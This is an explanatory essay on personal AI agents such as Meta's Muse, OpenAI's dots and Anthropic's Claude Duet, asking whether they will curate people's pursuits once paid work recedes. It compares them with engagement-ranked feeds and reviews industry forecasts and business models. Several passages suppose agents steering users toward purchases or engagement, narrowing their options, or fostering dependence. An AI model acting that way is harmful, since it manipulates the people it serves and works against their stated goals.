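# Personal AI agents as curators of people's projects in a world without work

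## How a personal agent differs from a feed

A personal agent is an AI system that remembers one person's goals and circumstances, makes suggestions unprompted and acts for that person across many services. Large AI companies offered such systems to the general public in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced one that is free for most uses, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described another that opened to paying subscribers worldwide in December. A feed, which is older and simpler, is a ranked stream of items that a platform chooses for a user, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or share.

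Feeds and personal agents both suggest things to people. The difference between them starts to matter if agents replace feeds as the usual way of finding activities, groups and aims, and it matters more in a post-labor world, where most people do not need paid work and most production can be done without them. A company that runs a feed has a commercial reason to hold people's attention, while its users may want help with something else, such as becoming the people they would like to be. This conflict is familiar from social media, but no one knows how it would change if one system shaped nearly all of a person's options for years, because no one has yet lived that way.

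### How a feed picks an item

Suppose Ruth has four free days a week. She spends much of that time watching short videos, but she says she wants to sing in a choir.

When Ruth opens the app, the platform has far more videos than it could score for her in the second or so she will wait, so it first makes a rough selection. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public document last updated in June 2026, describes this process. The system gathers reels from accounts the person follows, reels like those they recently interacted with, and reels from similar accounts. A lightweight model then narrows these to between 10 and 100 candidates.

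Next, other models predict Ruth's response to each candidate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for non-specialists, summarizes the method as asking how people like this user responded to posts like this one. Users count as similar mainly because they have engaged with similar posts. The responses Meta lists include how long the person will watch a reel and whether she will finish it, hide it, or go on to another.

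The system then combines the predictions into a score and sorts the candidates by it. In the simplest form,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one response (a like, a comment, a share) and each w is a weight that the company sets. Facebook adopted a formula of roughly this shape in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute reports, with a further adjustment for how close the user was to the person posting. YouTube ranks by expected watch time instead. Suppose the models give Ruth a 70% chance of opening a kitchen-renovation clip and expect her to watch 30 seconds of it if she does. The clip scores 21 seconds. A notice from a local choir, with a 10% chance and 15 seconds, scores 1.5, and Ruth will probably never scroll down to it. (The numbers are invented.)

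TikTok says that after its main feed ranks videos, a check replaces top-ranked ones that are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound. Feeds also occasionally show unfamiliar material to test whether the user likes it.

Finally, the app logs what Ruth does and uses the log to make its next predictions. Engineers also use the log to retrain the models. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos, assuming the videos are 20 seconds long and the person skips half of them. Feeds now rely mostly on patterns learned from such logs instead of hand-written rules. X published its ranking code in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes a system that ranks everything by predicted probabilities of engagement.

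Despite all that data, the predictions about any one person are poor. Users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5 in 100 on TikTok, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put up with this because they can quickly scroll past a bad recommendation.

### What the log contains and what Ruth says

Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, viewing time, accepted suggestions and return visits. Platforms rank by it because they can measure it within seconds for every item. A company may care about revenue, or about whether its users are content in a year's time, but it has no good way to connect either to the choice of one video on one evening, so it uses engagement as a stand-in. The choice of stand-in affects what people see. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with lurid thumbnails, and then moved to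 watch time.

A revealed preference is what a person seems to want, judging by what she does. Judging by Ruth's log, she prefers kitchen renovations. An ideal preference is what a person says, on reflection, she would like to want or choose. Ruth would like to be someone who goes out to sing on Tuesday evenings. There might be signs of this in her log too. If she watches a funny choir clip to the end, the feed will find her more choir clips. That counts as success by the feed's measure, but it doesn't bring her any closer to going out to sing.

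A feed could still help by accident. TikTok takes a user's region into account, so a local choir's post might reach Ruth, and she might join. The log would then mainly show that she had stopped watching on Tuesdays, and a system that predicts viewing gains nothing from that. The usual controls would not help her much either, because her wish is not about videos. The ones TikTok describes let a user refuse videos by marking one as uninteresting, filtering out keywords or restarting the feed.

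Some evidence suggests that even within a feed, ranking by engagement departs from what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's algorithm selected for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan material but may have reinforced echo chambers, so asking people what they want can have side effects too. The result bears only loosely on Ruth, whose wishes about how to live are much weightier than opinions about tweets.

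Three more terms describe her situation. Aspiration is the effort to acquire a value that one does not yet fully hold. Ruth likes the idea of choral singing more than any choral music she has heard, and she may have to rehearse for a winter before she cares about it the way long-standing members do. Her option set consists of the activities, communities and goals that she knows of and regards as open to her at a given time. It excludes the cathedral choir, which she assumes would turn her down, and a choir that meets in the library and takes anybody, which she has never heard of. A project is a pursuit, paid or unpaid, that organizes a person's time and effort over months or years. Choir would become a project if she joined and stayed. Watching videos is not a project because it doesn't organize her time and effort, even though it takes up as many hours.

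The system that serves Ruth can also change what she wants, which is called a preference shift. The Knight First Amendment Institute mentions in passing that when a feed tries out new material on a user to test for an interest, it may also create one.

### How a personal agent works

*PASK* (2026), a research design for such an agent, divides the work into three parts: detecting that the person needs something, building a model of the person from memory, and running continuously. Commercial agents have much the same parts and can also act in other services.

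Memory comes first because the other differences depend on it. A language model does not remember past conversations by itself, so the company keeps notes outside the model and supplies the relevant ones when needed. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In 2024 the system wrote a note mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as telling it to remember a trip. From 2025 a background process also wrote notes from past chats without such cues. The 2026 version revises the notes over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore". Users can read a summary of the notes and correct it.

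The agent uses its notes to build some picture of what the person is trying to do. In Meta's description, once someone shares a goal, the agent then helps them make a plan, fits it to their time and resources, and works on parts of it on its own.

A personal agent can also make suggestions that the user didn't ask for. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo introduced an early version of this at OpenAI called Pulse, which once a day combined a user's chats and feedback with connected apps such as email and calendar to produce a short set of updates. She reported that it had recommended painting techniques for her art practice and found weekend events for her family. Such an agent also needs to recognize when to stay silent. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that draw on one person's activity across several platforms, includes cases in which the user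 has asked for nothing and the correct response is silence, because the assistant could only raise a sensitive matter or invent a pretext.

The last difference is that a personal agent can act. Meta's agent can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate and pay, and it keeps working after the person closes the app. It asks for approval before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase.

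A personal agent could learn much about Ruth that her video log leaves out. She tells it that she wants to sing, and it stores the sentence. It could ask whether she reads music, see from her calendar that Tuesdays are free, find the library choir, and draft a note to the conductor for her to approve. After the first rehearsal, it could ask how it went. If she misses the next two, the agent would have a record of both her stated wish and behavior that conflicts with it.

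Someone then has to decide what the agent should do about the disagreement. It might remind her, drop the subject on the grounds that her absence shows what she really wants, or suggest something she is more likely to accept. If its makers judge it by accepted suggestions and return visits, they will be under pressure to favor the last option. An agent can be optimized for engagement as easily as a feed can. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* compared the two when OpenAI introduced Pulse, calling it a more proactive kind of AI and also "a new feed to scroll". The *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) argues for also judging agents by other measures, including whether they step in at the right moment and whether they support long-term goals.

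### The differences that matter

A video feed affects what Ruth watches, and through that perhaps what she buys or believes. A personal agent can cover more of her life. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg lists relationships, health, career, finances, home management and hobbies as areas for one personal agent. Such an agent can weigh one part of Ruth's life against another, for instance by judging that her back trouble and her budget both count against choir this year.

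A personal agent also works from stated goals. This is the most hopeful difference, since someone like Ruth can tell it her goal in her own words. But people say things idly, or to please, and they change their minds. An agent may then hold them to goals they never had or have since dropped, which a feed that ignores what they say doesn't do.

An agent's mistakes do more harm than a feed's because an agent acts for a person as well as showing them things. A feed can keep its audience even if 99 of every 100 suggestions are unsuitable, but Ruth would soon stop using an agent that wrote to 99 unsuitable choirs in her name. The workshop report therefore recommends designs that separate low-risk suggestions from interventions that commit the person to more. The ability to act is also useful, and may help someone like Ruth a great deal, because people who mean to do something often get stuck at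 the form or the first email.

A feed can hold half a million records on one user, so a personal agent's years of memory are less new than they sound. But an agent can keep notes as sentences about the user, while a feed records her behavior inside one app in a form she could not read. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) treats this readability as an advantage, and argues that any recommender built on language models should keep a record of each user's preferences that can be inspected and corrected.

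Even legible notes can narrow a person's options. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore. Without memory, the answer recommends the city's street-food halls. With memory, it ranks them lower because he dislikes cramped seating when he eats alone. The answer includes this reason, so he can object. Over many years, though, such notes could add up to lock-in, where a system's record of who a person was makes it harder for that person to change direction. The fix for out-of-date notes works best on facts with a date attached. A trip ends on a known day, but no date marks when "does not like performing in front of people" stops being true of Ruth.

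The last difference is that a personal agent can leave someone with fewer sources to compare. A person who uses two video apps, a search engine and a few friends can notice when one of them is steering her. If an agent does her searching, sorts her messages and screens her feeds, she is less likely to see what it left out. People can avoid this by running two agents or continuing to ask their friends. An agent can also protect its user from a platform's steering. *iAgent* (2025) proposes an agent that re-orders a platform's recommendations according to the user's own instructions. But it can only re-order what the platform provides, and the user would still depend on the agent for the order.

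### Two separate assumptions

The subject assumes both that people will learn of choirs, courses, friends and causes mainly through their agents, and that paid work will stop giving most lives their structure. The companies intend something like the first. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, an earlier letter by Zuckerberg, promises AI that helps each user "grow to become the person you aspire to be", and Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, planned for ChatGPT to understand people's goals and help them make progress unprompted. But evidence for one assumption is not evidence for the other. For example, people following their agents' advice wouldn't show that paid work is becoming less central to their lives.

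In his August essay, Zuckerberg expects everyone to have an agent that works around the clock, but he also predicts more employment over time. He argues in part that computing power will always be finite, so it will make more sense to use it to invent valuable new things than to automate existing jobs. If he is right, Ruth will have a job as well as an agent. The job will fill most of her week, and some of her colleagues will tell her things that her agent did not.

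Machines could also take over most production without agents becoming curators of people's projects. People might still find their pursuits through friends, clubs, notice boards or ordinary feeds, while agents only ran errands. Several of the examples OpenAI gives for its assistant are errands, such as catching a rise in an internet bill or claiming back the difference when a television goes on sale. An agent could do all of that for Ruth without helping her choose what to do on Tuesdays.

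## Forecasts that agents will organize people's free time

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has described in unusual detail how AI agents might guide people's lives outside work, but he expects most of those people to have jobs. Other people who expect agents to shape everyday choices tend to say little about the end of work. Those who do write about it seldom say what would help everyone fill the time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes closest to expecting both the end of work and agents that shape everyday choices.

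Most of these forecasters sell AI systems, so their predictions also serve as advertising. The predictions may still be right, but their makers' commercial interest is a reason to examine the arguments closely and to consider whether anyone could check the predictions later.

### Agents as guides to what people do

In the letter that Meta published on July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg argued mostly from history. He wrote that 90% of people were farmers two hundred years ago, and that technology has since freed people to spend less effort on survival and more on pursuits they choose. If the trend continues, he expects people to spend less time in office software and more time "creating and connecting", and he argued that an AI that knew a person deeply could help them become who they aspire to be. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to others in the industry, that AI should automate all valuable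 work and people should live on a "dole" of its output. The history supports only part of his case, because people did gain free time as farm work shrank, but they found their own pursuits without an agent.

On August 10, 2026, Meta published a longer essay by Zuckerberg that includes examples. His agent watches him train and gives him feedback. His daughter loves baking, so each weekend the agent plans a recipe, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions while they bake. This agent helps with something she already loves, but to organize people's free time, an agent would also have to propose things they had never tried. Zuckerberg promises a tutor that can teach adults new hobbies, but he gives no example of an agent leading someone to one.

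*Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a different kind of objection to the baking from Sherry Turkle, the founding director of MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self. She asked what the AI was doing that a loving father couldn't do, and she thinks Zuckerberg would have people delegate things that others savor. This matters more as free time grows, because planning and searching are part of many hobbies. Ruth may find looking for a choir a chore, but someone else might enjoy visiting five choirs more than joining one.

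Zuckerberg expects more employment, partly because he thinks computing power will stay scarce and partly because he thinks people have an endless demand for new experiences. He argues that new kinds of work, such as one-person studios that design custom toys or furniture, will meet that demand. He says recent statistics suggest that people's abilities may grow as fast as automation does, but he doesn't say which statistics. He also expects a much harder transition if companies that focus on automating office work lead the field. This condition makes his forecast hard to refute, because if jobs did disappear, he could say that the wrong companies had won.

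Neither document gives a date by which most people will have an agent. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* reports that Zuckerberg has predicted billions of users within five years, which can be checked by 2031. But that count would include people whose agents only book flights, so it wouldn't show whether agents had changed what people do with their lives. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test*, sceptics see his vision as new branding for the same business of engagement and ads.

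When OpenAI launched Pulse in September 2025, Simo wrote that wealthy people have always had assistants who anticipate their needs, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. She expects the real breakthrough to come when AI assistants act on people's goals without waiting for a prompt. Her comparison is a good argument that people would want this sort of help, but a weaker one that they would want help choosing their goals, since a human assistant usually books the trip and leaves the employer to decide where to go. Simo gave no date for the breakthrough, and she was launching a paid feature. Her figure suggests that agents could add to people's free time without anyone losing a job, although an agent on a phone can't do physical chores such as laundry.

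Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company wants to develop AI that helps people "pursue their passions", The Next Web reports. Wang was describing a goal, not making a forecast that later events could prove wrong. Meta's rivals OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were mainly offering agents for office work in August 2026, according to Osmonbekov.

### Assistants between people and feeds

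In May 2025, in Hard Fork's podcast episode *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future*, Hassabis described an assistant that would shield people from feeds. He said that people could instruct it in ordinary language, and that "it protects your attention from being assaulted by other algorithms". He reasoned that a person has only one brain, and by the time they find one useful thing in a social media stream, the rest of the stream has already affected their mood and concentration. The assistant would read the stream for them and return only the useful part. Ruth's agent, for example, could read the local groups and tell her that the library choir has room for another alto, without showing her the posts about kitchen renovations.

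Hassabis also hopes that assistants will recommend "amazing things that you didn't realize you would enjoy". Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* lists the same aim for its Gemini app, as well as doing people's chores. But feeds also recommend unfamiliar things, and an assistant that did this well would have the same opportunity to hold people's attention. One of the podcast's hosts wondered how Google's advertising team would feel about an assistant that kept other algorithms away from people.

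He gave no date for this assistant, but he later named a technical obstacle. In an interview that CMSWire published in early 2026, he called Google's first personalized version "baby steps". He wanted an assistant to do more than hold a user's data in its context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time. Ideally, he said, the model itself would change as it got to know the person, but no one had yet worked out how to do that. If someone does, people may lose the ability to read and correct what an assistant has learned about them, as they can with written notes, because that information would be in the model's parameters.

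Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted in January 2025 that within a few years "all of our digital diet will be mediated by AI assistants". He made the prediction in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. At the United Nations on June 23, 2026, he said that this was already happening to a large extent, since people now take their questions to an assistant instead of a library or a primary source. He compared future users to managers with a digital staff that follows them everywhere.

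He considers this dangerous if the assistants all come from a handful of companies on the American West Coast and in China. Among other things, he fears a loss of diversity in people's "centers of interest". This could happen with pastimes. Suppose three or four agents advise most of a country, and all are slightly more likely to suggest pottery than singing. Many people will take up pottery and some small choirs will run short of singers, even if every suggestion suited the person who received it.

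A survey could test LeCun's forecast by measuring how much of what people read and watch reaches them through an assistant, but he cites no such figure. He also has an interest in the forecast. At Davos he still worked for Meta, which sells the smart glasses he used as his example. He now promotes Project Tapestry, a plan for partners in many countries to train an open model together, and in June 2026 he used the same forecast to argue for it, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He told his audience at the United Nations, though, that human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years.

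### Whether paid work will end

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do if AI went well and machines could do every job better than people. He doesn't predict such a world. People might fill their time with hobbies, but many hobbies might also lose their point if a machine could produce the same result without the effort. One of his examples is shopping, where a system that knew a person's tastes well enough could choose for them. An agent that finds people's pursuits for them raises the same problem. Part of Bostrom's answer is that people can set themselves goals that only their own effort can meet, or value an activity for its own sake. For example, a person might want to sing in a choir even if a machine could sing the part better.

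In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published on June 18, Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, in 2030, give or take a year, but he gave no date for the end of work. He thinks the technology will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. If people get it right, he expects a world without scarcity, which will need a new kind of economic system and then philosophers who can say what meaning and purpose are.

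He is less definite about jobs. In 2025 he told Hard Fork that over the next five to ten years AI would disrupt some jobs and create others that were usually more interesting, but that it was very hard to predict what would happen after that. At Stanford he criticized other AI leaders for sounding far too certain. In 2031 anyone will be able to check whether AI has reached the level he describes, but even if it has, that won't settle how long people will go on working or whether everyone will share in the abundance. He called how to distribute it a political question.

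In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a starker warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as Eadicicco and Stewart reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*. That would be terrible for people starting out, but most workers would still have jobs, so even this is a long way from a post-labor world. The warning could help Amodei commercially, though it might seem to be against his interest, because employers could learn from it how much work his product might do.

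The economist Tyler Cowen expects more leisure but no mass unemployment. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind on July 8, Cowen (2026) said that many jobs will still require humans. He also pointed to comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a job to someone who is worse at it if the better worker has something more valuable to do. Zuckerberg's point about scarce computing power depends on the same idea. Suppose an hour of a computer's time could go either to drug design worth $1,000 or to a singing lesson worth $40. As long as computers are scarce, their owners will use them to design drugs, and the singing teacher will keep her job even if a computer could teach better. Once there are enough computers for all the drug design anyone wants, additional computers can teach singing, and the teacher will struggle to charge more than a computer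 costs to run. So comparative advantage gives people useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to live on.

More unusually, Cowen expects people to work intensely for years and then have a long stretch of free time. He argues that AI raises the reward for working hard now, because people who learn to use it early will get ahead of those who wait. He says that AI has made him busier. Leisure that comes after years of work would continue an existing trend. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work 15 hours a week, but they kept working much longer weeks and took much of their extra leisure as retirement.

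If Cowen is right, Ruth will have hardly any free days in her thirties, rather than four a week. She will get seven free days a week, but only when she is much older. By then her agent will have detailed notes on her, but they will describe someone who was always too busy to sing.

Cowen doesn't sell agents, and he gives no date for the extra leisure. He points out that the United States took 40 years to make the best use of electricity, and he thinks AI will take less time than that but more than a year or two. At 64, he doesn't expect to see the leisure himself unless AI greatly extends his life. Economists could eventually test his view by checking whether people's free time has grown mainly at the end of their lives.

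Cowen also forecasts where people will seek guidance, whatever happens to jobs. He thinks they will take their religious questions to AI systems more than to pastors, rabbis or imams, and that perhaps 2% of people will use AI to create their own sacred books. He expects extreme religious diversity as a result. LeCun worries that a few assistants will make people more alike, but Cowen's example suggests that assistants could have the opposite effect when people use them to make something, not only to choose from what they offer.

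### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People could hand many decisions to AI while they still have jobs, and in November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how far this should go. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The article cited unnamed people who knew of the company's internal discussions. Supporters of this view say that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and that it would likewise be irrational for people to keep making other decisions that AI makes better. Critics told Mills that this was a slippery slope toward giving up free will.

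Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he had suggested, as one possible future economy, that AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. This suggestion is the part of the dispute most relevant to free time. People in such an economy would not depend on wages, but an AI system would still decide which of their activities to reward. Ruth might receive more for singing in public than for watching videos at home, and she might then join a choir for the income. But Amodei has also said that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

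Without naming Anthropic, his rivals objected to the idea of handing control to AI. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay" with it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "terrible idea".

On the day the Axios report came out, Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguishes letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*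 (2026). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. All of these executives sell AI, and Anthropic had gone public the week before.

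It is hard to say where an agent that suggests pursuits falls in Amodei's distinction. It doesn't govern anyone, but its advice about how to spend one's time can go on for decades, whereas a drive to the airport ends and the passenger can tell whether it went well. The argument from self-driving cars doesn't carry over easily either. Researchers have no figure comparable to crashes per mile for whether Ruth should have taken up singing or pottery, so it would be much harder to show that her agent chooses better than she does.

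People could also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand the financial and political systems around them. An agent's influence over one person could grow in a similar way, as that person accepts thousands of small suggestions. The safeguards that companies describe mostly apply to actions rather than suggestions. Meta's examples of steps that need the user's approval don't include anything like choosing which choirs to mention to Ruth.

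## What personal agents did in 2026

By the end of October 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all offered personal agents, and more than 10 million people had set up Meta's. In the companies' published examples, agents mostly run errands, shop and do office work for people who already know what they want to do. Very few of the examples show agents suggesting new pursuits.

The agents are too new to have left much public evidence of their effects. Chatbots, which people have been asking for personal advice for several years, are better documented. Those records give some reason for concern, because users tend to give high ratings to conversations that may be bad for them.

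### Four products

OpenAI's Pulse, the daily set of updates launched in September 2025, was the simplest of the four. Users could rate the updates and request topics for the next day. Pulse mostly provided information, so it had little need for their approval. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers on its Pro plan, which then cost $200 a month.

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026. Using it is like texting someone, and people can name their agent and choose how it talks. According to Meta, Muse can act on a detail that a person mentioned only once, and will forget a detail if told to. It can base suggestions on something the person has saved or planned, such as a dinner party. It also notifies the person when something changes in a task it is working on.

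A second agent, Sentinel, controls what Muse can do online. If Ruth tells Muse to put her on a choir's mailing list, Muse proposes the step, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks Ruth. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, she could let Muse read her email but not send any, or give it permission for a single task. Meta's executives told Axios they were wary of asking about every small step, because people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. So Muse goes ahead with minor actions that the person has already authorized.

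OpenAI's dots followed on September 29. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The company's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot gradually learns a person's preferences, way of thinking and standards. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next step. In late October, OpenAI began letting dots text unrequested updates to some American users.

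Purchases have stricter rules. Before a Dots agent buys something through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects people to delegate more of this over time.

Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet on October 21, with a waitlist. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) says it is for professionals and small-business owners with too much to keep track of. Duet starts with any memories and app connections a subscriber already has in Claude. It sends a short brief each morning and otherwise messages the person only when something needs their attention. In the demonstration on Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page, it asks before paying a fee or sending an email.

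Only Meta has given a useful count of users. Zuckerberg told investors on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*). That is roughly 1 in 40 people in the two countries, with 1 in 150 using it on a given day. It was a fast start, but setting up a free agent takes little commitment, and the figures don't show what people did with it.

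For OpenAI, we have only an upper limit on how many people have a dot, based on the number of paying ChatGPT users, because dots require a paid plan. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026). At first, dots were available only on the expensive plans. Altman said that dots use a lot of computing power and that a small launch would help OpenAI learn how people used them (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). The cheaper Plus plan has included dots since December 2, so Plus subscribers have had them for a few weeks at most.

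### What the agents do in the companies' examples

OpenAI describes dots as agents "built to handle everything" on its launch page, *Introducing dots*, but the examples that it, Meta and Anthropic give are narrower. The table below sorts 23 of them: eight from Meta's launch post, the five everyday ones from OpenAI's December announcement, five tasks from Anthropic's announcement, and five items from the morning brief on Anthropic's product page.

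| Type of example | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errands | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Purchases and sales | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Work tasks | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Long-term projects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Communities | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Some of these examples could go in another row of the table. Anthropic's morning brief is for the owner of a growing café business, and one of its items is a new café in Chicago. That counts as a work task here, though opening a café is also a project. The long-term projects are a training plan, which Muse adjusts as the rest of the person's life changes, and a side business, for which a dot builds a website and looks for customers. In the community example, a dot notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts.

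In all 23 examples, the person has already chosen the pursuit. The café owner has opened two cafés before, and Duet builds the checklist for the third from the records of those openings. The volunteer is already organizing the event. Meta says Muse can take on "big audacious goals", but the process it describes starts when a person shares a goal. That would be fine for Ruth, who knows she wants to sing, but less useful to someone with four free days a week and no idea what to do with them. A post-labor world might have many such people.

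In one of Meta's examples, someone saves a recipe video on Instagram and Muse turns it into a grocery list. If most people used agents this way, feeds would still have most of the influence over what people took up, and agents would make it easier to act on what feeds showed them.

The weekend events that Pulse found for Simo's family come closest to a new pursuit. Attending one is a small commitment, but people discover hobbies that way.

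These examples are advertising, so they show what the companies think will sell. Help finding something worth doing for ten years is harder to explain in an advertisement than a $300 refund on a television, even if an agent can provide it. Most people who now pay for agents also presumably have jobs and too little time. The examples may therefore understate what agents can do for someone who asks an open question.

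An early tester had a similar experience, though. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Casey Newton of Platformer had a dot draft an email to a lawyer, answer a bookkeeper's questions and help complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease and searching city websites. The dot also declined a radio show's invitation because of a conflict in his schedule. A good assistant does this sort of thing, but it shows that an agent can affect a person's options without suggesting anything. If Ruth's agent turned down a choir's invitation because she had a dentist's appointment, she might have preferred to move the appointment.

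Other companies' rules can also limit what agents offer. Axios reports that some retailers and service providers ban agents, and that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks businesses to make sure their sites don't block agents by accident. An agent that can book at one place but not at another has a practical reason to suggest the first. The library choir might be at a disadvantage because people join it by turning up on a Tuesday and talking to the conductor.

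### How the companies earn money from agents

Unlike most feeds, the agents released in 2026 don't depend mainly on advertising, and this changes the conflict between the company and its users.

Muse is free for most uses, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for people who want more. It carries no advertising. Wang told Axios that the subscriptions help cover computing costs and that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. By late September, Zuckerberg had said that Meta planned to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions.

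A commission rewards a company for getting people to spend, not for holding their attention. Meta would earn more if Muse quickly found Ruth something to buy than if it chatted with her all evening. Suppose Meta took 2% (the numbers here are invented). If Ruth took up pottery and spent $1,000 on a course and a wheel, Meta would earn $20. If she joined the library choir, which is free, it would earn nothing. An agent that maximized commissions would therefore suggest pottery, even if she were six times as likely to join the choir.

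Nothing in Meta's launch post suggests that Muse ranks its suggestions by commission. Muse could still come to favor suggestions that lead to purchases, for example if Meta judged new versions partly by how many purchases people completed. Many of the things people might do after paid work, such as singing, walking, gardening on a shared plot or looking after grandchildren, cost little, so a company that relies on commissions would earn little from them.

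Meta also says that Muse doesn't share a person's conversations, or the data on the agent's own computer, with its advertising systems. This is a substantial promise, because people tell an agent things they wouldn't type into a search box. If Ruth tells Muse that she is lonely, Meta's ad systems shouldn't get that information from Muse. The rule applies to data leaving the agent, so Muse can still receive information from Meta's other services, such as the recipe saved on Instagram. It is also unclear how the rule applies when Muse buys something from a shop that reports its sales to Meta to measure the shop's own advertising.

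Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models unless they opt out; the promise about advertising doesn't cover training. Meta also planned to release a version before the end of 2026 that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read it.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their agents through subscriptions. Until OpenAI gave Plus subscribers access, using a dot on a personal account required a subscription of at least $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Anthropic includes Duet in its existing Pro and Max plans during the preview and hasn't said what it will charge afterwards.

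A company that sells subscriptions wants people to keep paying, but each additional hour of use costs it money. Shao reports that Duet checks a person's accounts only every few hours, because continual checks would reach the subscriber's usage limit much faster. A company that runs a feed has no comparable reason to leave people alone. A subscription company could still profit from making people dependent on its agent, since someone who can't organize a week without it is unlikely to cancel.

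It isn't clear that subscriptions can pay for agents for everyone. Altman told reporters that people should expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday. OpenAI already shows ads to users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan in several countries, but not to Plus and Pro users, according to its notes from April. It is also expanding its shopping business. Chaya Nayak, who leads its work on monetization and payments, described the wallet as the next step after helping people find products, since OpenAI also wants to help them complete the purchase. If a free agent for billions of people depends on advertising or shopping, the people with the least money will use the agents whose providers have the strongest reasons to steer them. In a post-labor world without generous public incomes, most people could be in that position.

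### What people ask chatbots about their lives

The best records of how people take advice from AI come from chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) studied a random sample of more than a million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. AI models sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher had to read them.

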